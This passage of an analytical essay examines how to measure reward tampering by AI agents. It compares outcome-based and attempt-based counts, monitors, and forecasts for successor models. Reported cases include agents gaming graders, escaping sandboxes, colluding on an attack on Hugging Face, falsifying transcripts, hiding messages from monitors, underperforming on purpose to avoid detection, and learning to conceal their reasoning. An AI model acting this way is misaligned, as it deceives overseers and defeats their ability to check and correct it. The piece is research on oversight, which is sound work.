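That rationale contains most of what the two formal definitions require. The agent expected its act to change the measurement, and it chose the act over the harder work of speeding up the code. It didn't describe the act as cheating, but neither definition requires that, and the law of attempt doesn't either.

The other 28% of exploit episodes had no rationale. Thaman warns that written reasoning may not reflect how a model made its decision, and cites evidence that models can hack without mentioning it in their reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would therefore miss some exploits.

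Thaman's labels come from fixed rules applied to logs of what each agent read, wrote and ran. In a manual check of 50 flagged runs, three were false alarms, in which the agent had listed a folder's contents but not used the answers inside. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no misses, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6% of unflagged runs, close to the average exploit rate of 6.5%. The rules also flag efforts to crash or stall the grader, which earn no credit. Flagging these efforts is a good way to include failed attempts, but a badly written program that runs out of memory could look much the same.

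### Which mistakes matter for which purpose

The outcome definition can also count honest mistakes as tampering. EleutherAI measured reward hacking in training as the difference between the scores from a secure and an exploitable grader. Many of the apparent hacks in one run were honest attempts with bugs, which passed because the exploitable grader had too few tests. The smallest model in its later experiments, Qwen 3 4B, had a high pass rate on the exploit based on weak tests because its honest attempts often failed on unusual cases.

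An outcome measure counts accidents as tampering and misses failed and redundant attempts, while an act measure can wrongly flag an agent that was debugging or tidying up. Which error is worse depends on what the measurement is for.

Someone correcting a benchmark score should use the gap between observed and true reward. A false pass makes the score wrong whether it came from tampering or weak tests, and a failed tampering attempt doesn't affect the score, so purpose is irrelevant. Treating every edited test file as a failure would wrongly mark down correct programs like Gemini's.

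A monitor that selects runs for human review can tolerate many false positives. In the METR example, reviewers would find 15 hacks by reading about 50 runs instead of all 789. The three hacks that the judge missed are a more serious problem, because nobody would review them.

During training, a missed attempt may receive a reward that makes the next one more likely, and a false accusation discourages good work. In one of Wong and colleagues' experiments, a language-model judge was only about 50% accurate during training but caught roughly 85–95% of strict hacks. Penalising everything it flagged still protected against hacking, but the model learned the coding task much less well. A developer who mainly wants to prevent hacking might accept the weaker coding performance. But if most of the false accusations are for one useful kind of act, such as repairing a faulty test, the model may learn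 to stop doing it.

Researchers can often compare models without judging individual acts. Suppose an agent edits test files on 7% of tasks when the tests determine its score and on 4% when nothing depends on them. Scoring then accounts for edits on about 3% of tasks, and a researcher can report that figure without deciding which edits those were. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used a similar subtraction to compare hostile customers with friendly ones. The method would miss an agent that tampers from habit, because that agent would edit the tests equally often in both conditions.

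Researchers should be most cautious when they publicly claim that a particular model tried to cheat in a particular run. Besides a changed file, they need evidence of what the agent expected the change to do, from its reasoning or from repeated runs in which the change could no longer affect its score.

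## Whether attempts predict what more capable successors will do

A developer who counts tampering attempts may care less about the agent that made them than about the more capable system that will replace it. The case for forecasting from attempts has three premises:

1. Attempts to tamper fail today mainly because agents lack skill.
2. Agents will become more skilled.
3. Successors will inherit the inclination to tamper.

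If all three premises are true, today's attempts predict future successful tampering better than today's reward gaps do, because the gaps stay small only while agents lack the skill to tamper successfully. In the four-factor product, o × a × s × u, the first two premises imply that s, the chance that interference takes effect, will rise, and the third implies that a, the chance that the agent tries, will stay about the same.

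### Lack of skill and strong safeguards

The best evidence for the first premise comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

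Many of the agents' mistakes were elementary. 80,000 Hours' discussion of the findings, *Landmark new METR report* (2026), describes models that tried to hide messages from AI monitors by writing in Base64, a common encoding that the monitors could read just as well. David Rein, a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, put together 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart.

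Other attempts fail for reasons that have little to do with skill. In Atinafu and Cohen's locked settings, an agent could write a perfectly good patch to the evaluation script and gain nothing, because the software scored a clean copy. A better programmer would have gained nothing either. It helps to split s in two:

s = (1 − b) × k

Here b is the chance that a safeguard stops the attempt, and k is the chance that the agent carries it out correctly if nothing stops it. The weak agent in the earlier example had s = 0.05. If it faced no safeguards and botched 95% of its attempts, then b = 0 and k = 0.05, and a more skilled successor could do far better. If it never made a mistake but safeguards stopped 95% of its attempts, then b = 0.95 and k = 1, and a successor would have to get around the safeguards to do better. A count of failed attempts can't distinguish these two cases, so a forecaster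 also needs to know why each attempt failed.

Safeguards improve too. Thaman compared ordinary test environments with hardened ones that restricted access to files, checked each step and protected the files used for scoring. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed about 83% of tasks. But Thaman expects diminishing returns from such measures unless evaluators keep updating them as models improve.

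The second premise is the safest of the three. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months because capabilities were advancing quickly. But s depends on skill relative to safeguards, and some safeguards will last longer than others. Scoring a clean copy works however well an agent edits its own copy, while an exposed password is safe only until an agent thinks to look for it.

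### A successor that also does better honest work

A more skilled agent is better at both tampering and its assigned work. Being better at the work lowers u, the chance that honest work would have scored lower, which makes a gap between observed and true reward less likely. The next table continues the example of the weak agent, which has an opportunity to tamper on every task.

| Agent | a | s | u | Gap rate |
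|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent today | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 2.1% |
| Successor that tampers more skilfully | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 37.8% |
| Successor that also solves more tasks | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.8% |

Better tampering alone multiplies the gap rate by 18. If the successor also gets better at honest work, the increase shrinks by more than two-thirds, but the rate is still about five times its original value. The successor would have to solve about 96% of the tasks honestly to keep the rate at 2.1%.

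The strong agent from the same example attempts tampering on only 10% of tasks, but it has a gap on 4.5% of tasks today, more than twice the weak agent's rate. If both agents' successors have s = 0.9 and u = 0.2, and each inherits its predecessor's inclination to tamper, the strong agent's successor will have a gap on 1.8% of tasks and the weak agent's successor on 10.8%. Under these assumptions, today's attempt rates correctly predict which successor will have the higher gap rate, but today's gap rates do not.

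Whether u falls depends on the work people give the successor. On a fixed benchmark, u probably will fall, as on the easiest LeetCode problems, where Li and colleagues' randomly audited models nearly always tampered but rarely needed to. But people tend to give more capable systems harder work.

Harder tasks can also raise a. Thaman wrote a standard and a hard version of each task, with the same shortcuts available in both. The hard versions had, for example, more data, tighter time limits and misleading files, and the median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the hard versions more often. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and two Claude models that had never exploited the standard versions reached 1.8% and 1.2%. The two Claude increases are small enough that they could be chance, but an increase in all 13 models is good evidence of a general effect.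 A forecast that uses a from today's tasks may therefore be too low for a successor doing harder ones.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face soon illustrated the second premise. OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environments during a cybersecurity evaluation to carry out the attack. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings the next month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

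Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had expected to find that they were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had already found a cheat that gave them the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the automated scorer so that they could fool it, because they expected it to check how they had reached their answers.

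OpenAI's scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores. Much of the incident was therefore a failed attempt at tampering on a very large scale. An agent that submitted an answer from the cheat already had an unearned reward, so r̂ was higher than ṙ. Targeting Hugging Face was the most harmful thing the agents did, but it did not widen this gap, which would have been the same if the agent had simply submitted the answer days earlier.

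Earlier acts had given some warning, but the published accounts don't show that failed attempts did. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access, which were small successes for the agents. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating.

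OpenAI found another sign when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved in the incident. As training went on, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI's measure is close to an attempt rate, since an agent can search for hidden files without finding any. However, OpenAI does not report how many searches failed. It also produced the measure after the incident, using a monitor it had improved with hindsight.

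OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It had similar monitors in July but did not run them on these evaluations.

Anthropic also took about seven months to find an early incident, and an early attempt can't serve as a warning until someone reads the log. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the set containing this incident. The company found the incident only after it came across those transcripts in August.

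These incidents changed at least one published forecast. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. It based this forecast on what models had done rather than on their scores, although the models in these incidents had gained access, not just attempted to.

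Any such forecast depends on the setting. The OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards on a very hard evaluation of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. A rate from the evaluation would therefore badly overestimate the danger to ordinary users, though it would still be the right rate for the next evaluation run in the same way.

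### Inheritance from one model to the next

The third premise is the weakest, although there are good reasons to expect successors to inherit some behavior. Developers often reuse training environments, including their loopholes, and they train new models on the outputs of old ones. Rogero describes a harmless example in which a reward model that OpenAI had built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained later models on some of the resulting outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A habit of editing tests could spread in the same way.

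Successful tampering should be easier to pass on than failed tampering. An attempt that never works earns no extra reward, so training doesn't specifically reinforce it. Once a more skilled model succeeds in a few attempts, tampering can quickly become more frequent because, as Li and colleagues show, an uncaught hack receives its largest advantage when few other responses to the problem pass.

Recent Anthropic models are strong evidence against the idea that successors simply inherit their predecessors' behavior. The company tests its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports one evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, while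 Mythos 5.2, released later the same year, did so in 3.1%.

The newer model was at least as skilled as the older one. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding security flaws. If the weak agent's attempt rate fell by the same factor as Anthropic's figure, from 60% to about 4.8%, a successor with s = 0.9 and u = 0.7 would have a gap on 3.0% of tasks instead of 37.8%.

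Anthropic's other sandbox test, Siren, gives a more complicated picture. As O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, explain, it gives a model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help. Faisal puts the rate of misuse at 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and no more than 1.6% for the newest models. Misuse here means using what lies outside in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Yet the newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. A researcher who counts every reach as an attempt will find that the inclination is still common, and one who counts only misuse will find that it has almost gone. (Taking a file from outside a sandbox is not reward tampering either, though both involve going beyond what the task allows.)

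Mythos 5 also had a high rate outside Anthropic's artificial scenarios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. That rate of 21% is close to the model's 25.8% in Siren, but probably by luck, because the settings differ so much. Tests of Mythos 5 were useful for predicting its behaviour in other settings, but they would have been a poor guide to the behaviour of Mythos 5.2.

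Anthropic does not fully know why its newer models improved. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the company's researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes something similar within a single model's development. All of the severe incidents Anthropic had observed involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, before some of its most effective training interventions.

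Results from other companies also vary widely between models. Thaman tested two DeepSeek models that share the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly on examples, exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was then trained by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Among Anthropic's Sonnet models in the same benchmark, the rate rose from 0.6% for version 3.5 to 3.9% for 3.7, then fell to zero for 4.5. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor and 10% for the model before that. In both the Anthropic and OpenAI series, the trend across the first two models would have wrongly predicted the third.

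Even models from one company can differ widely on the same tasks. In Thaman's benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while its o3 had a rate of 11.8%. The studies Rogero reviews have conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more.

An attempt rate can at best indicate what a successor will do if the developer keeps the relevant parts of training the same. A developer who finds that a model often reaches outside its sandbox has a good reason to change the training, and if the change works, the successor will make fewer attempts than the earlier rate predicted. Anthropic's falling rates may be an example. They are evidence that successors don't automatically inherit the behaviour, but they may also show that it was worth measuring.

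### Whether clumsy misbehaviour comes first

In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it is strong enough not to, so there would be no visible attempts to count. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has argued for a "sordid stumble" instead, in which a system with bad values reveals them through clumsy misbehaviour well before it can hide them, so developers have a warning and some time to respond.

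The disagreement is partly about which skills develop first, and METR's findings from early 2026 support Goertzel's view. The most capable models METR tested could complete almost all of its software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours, but they could hardly recognise a good plan for evading a monitor. METR also found that agents were much weaker at tasks where they could not safely make many small attempts and learn from the results. Evading a monitor is usually such a task, because one obvious mistake can get an agent caught.

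Training could remove that difficulty. If a developer penalises everything a monitor catches, the model can practise against that monitor thousands of times without any lasting consequence. Rogero cites research finding that when developers use a monitor of a model's written reasoning in this way, the model can learn to conceal its reasoning while continuing to hack. Clumsy attempts might then disappear because the model had learned to hack more skilfully, while its inclination to hack remained.

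The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both views. OpenAI's agents visibly misbehaved weeks before the attack, as Goertzel would expect, but the company did not understand the signs in time. Cotra found that the agents had not tried very hard to deceive human investigators, but they were developing ways to falsify their transcripts to fool the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts she studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because later systems could hide their tracks better and companies could play down what they find.

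Both sides can agree that a visible attempt is bad news, but they differ on how reassuring it is to see none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of models are inclined to tamper and the rest never try. If nine in ten of the inclined models misbehave visibly in testing, a clean record reduces the chance that a model is inclined from 20% to about 2%. If only one in ten does, a clean record reduces it to about 18%.

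### What a falling attempt rate can mean

If a model attempts tampering less often than its predecessor, training may have weakened its inclination to tamper. The drop could also have several less reassuring causes, each of which would need a different follow-up test.

| Possible reason for the fall | What a further test would find |
|---|---|
| Training weakened the inclination | Few attempts with unfamiliar tools and prompts |
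| The model recognises tests | More attempts when the test is harder to recognise |
| The model is waiting for a better chance | Attempts where the gain is large and detection unlikely |
| The model hides its attempts | Unearned scores with no matching attempt in the log |
| The tasks have become easy for it | More attempts on harder tasks |

Test recognition alone could explain Anthropic's results only if Mythos 5.2 recognised tests very often. If it were as inclined to use outside material as Mythos 5 but never did so when it recognised a test, it would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios, a very high but not impossible share, to bring the rate of use down from 39% to 3.1%.

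Siren's results count against this explanation. The newest models reached outside their sandbox in at least 21% of Siren's scenarios, but a model that recognised nearly every test, and behaved well whenever it did, would hardly ever do so. This argument is only suggestive, because Siren is a separate test and a model that recognised it might still see no harm in looking outside.

An outcome measure has the advantage when attempts are hidden. If an agent erases its edit from the log but the edit still works, the observed reward will exceed the true reward, and a researcher can find the gap by rerunning the work with trusted tests. A careful agent can make the gap harder to find. 80,000 Hours describes a model that obtained the answer key and then deliberately submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal that it had cheated.

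Changing the prompt can also lower the rate of attempts, so researchers should compare models on identical scenarios, as Siren does. In Anthropic's tests, naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its boundaries made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Removing wording that gave the model broad authority, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 points.

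A rising attempt rate is also ambiguous, because a more capable agent may notice loopholes its predecessor missed and so make more attempts without being more willing to tamper. The factor a combines noticing and willingness, since it also counts opportunities the agent has not noticed. To separate them, researchers could point out the loophole to both models and see which one uses it, although this might also look like permission.

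### Counting outcomes, attempts or both

These difficulties give defenders of the outcome definition a good reply. The inclination to tamper changes so much between models that it may be better to wait for the successor and directly measure the gap between its observed and true reward, without judging what it was trying to do.

However, a developer may need the forecast before it can safely run the test. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their capabilities. The engineers who built the isolated environment had to decide how strong to make it before anyone knew the result. If earlier models' reward gaps were small because their attempts had failed, those gaps would have been a poor basis for that decision.

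Another position is to give a failed attempt the same weight as a successful one. This makes sense for estimating a, because an agent whose edit fails through bad luck has shown the same willingness as one whose edit works. Lawyers who justify punishing attempts by the offender's dangerousness reason similarly. But equal weights are wrong for predicting near-term damage, because a successful attempt also shows ability. Failed attempts also differ in why they failed. A successor may not repeat a typing error, but an edit to a file that the grader never reads will fail however often a successor tries it.

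The third position, choosing a measure to suit the purpose, is the most defensible. The gap between observed and true reward is the right measure for correcting a benchmark score, but a security team planning for the next model needs to know how often the current one attempts tampering and which attempts would have succeeded without a safeguard. A developer who wants to know whether training has made a model less inclined to tamper needs attempt rates from varied settings, along with trusted scores to detect attempts missing from the log.

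The danger is that a company can choose its measure after seeing the results. Anthropic reported both that its newest models reached outside the sandbox in up to 32% of scenarios and that they misused what they found in no more than 1.6%, but it could have reported only one of these figures. Researchers can reduce this danger by choosing their measure in advance and publishing attempts, successes and reasons for failure separately.

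A forecast from attempts should also give a range for a. Suppose the developer of the weak agent expects its successor to have s = 0.9 and u = 0.2. The successor's gap rate will be 10.8% if it inherits the whole inclination (a = 0.6), but 0.9% if new training reduces a to 0.05. This twelvefold difference comes entirely from the third premise, so the developer would learn more by measuring a again after each major change to training than by refining its estimate of the successor's skill.
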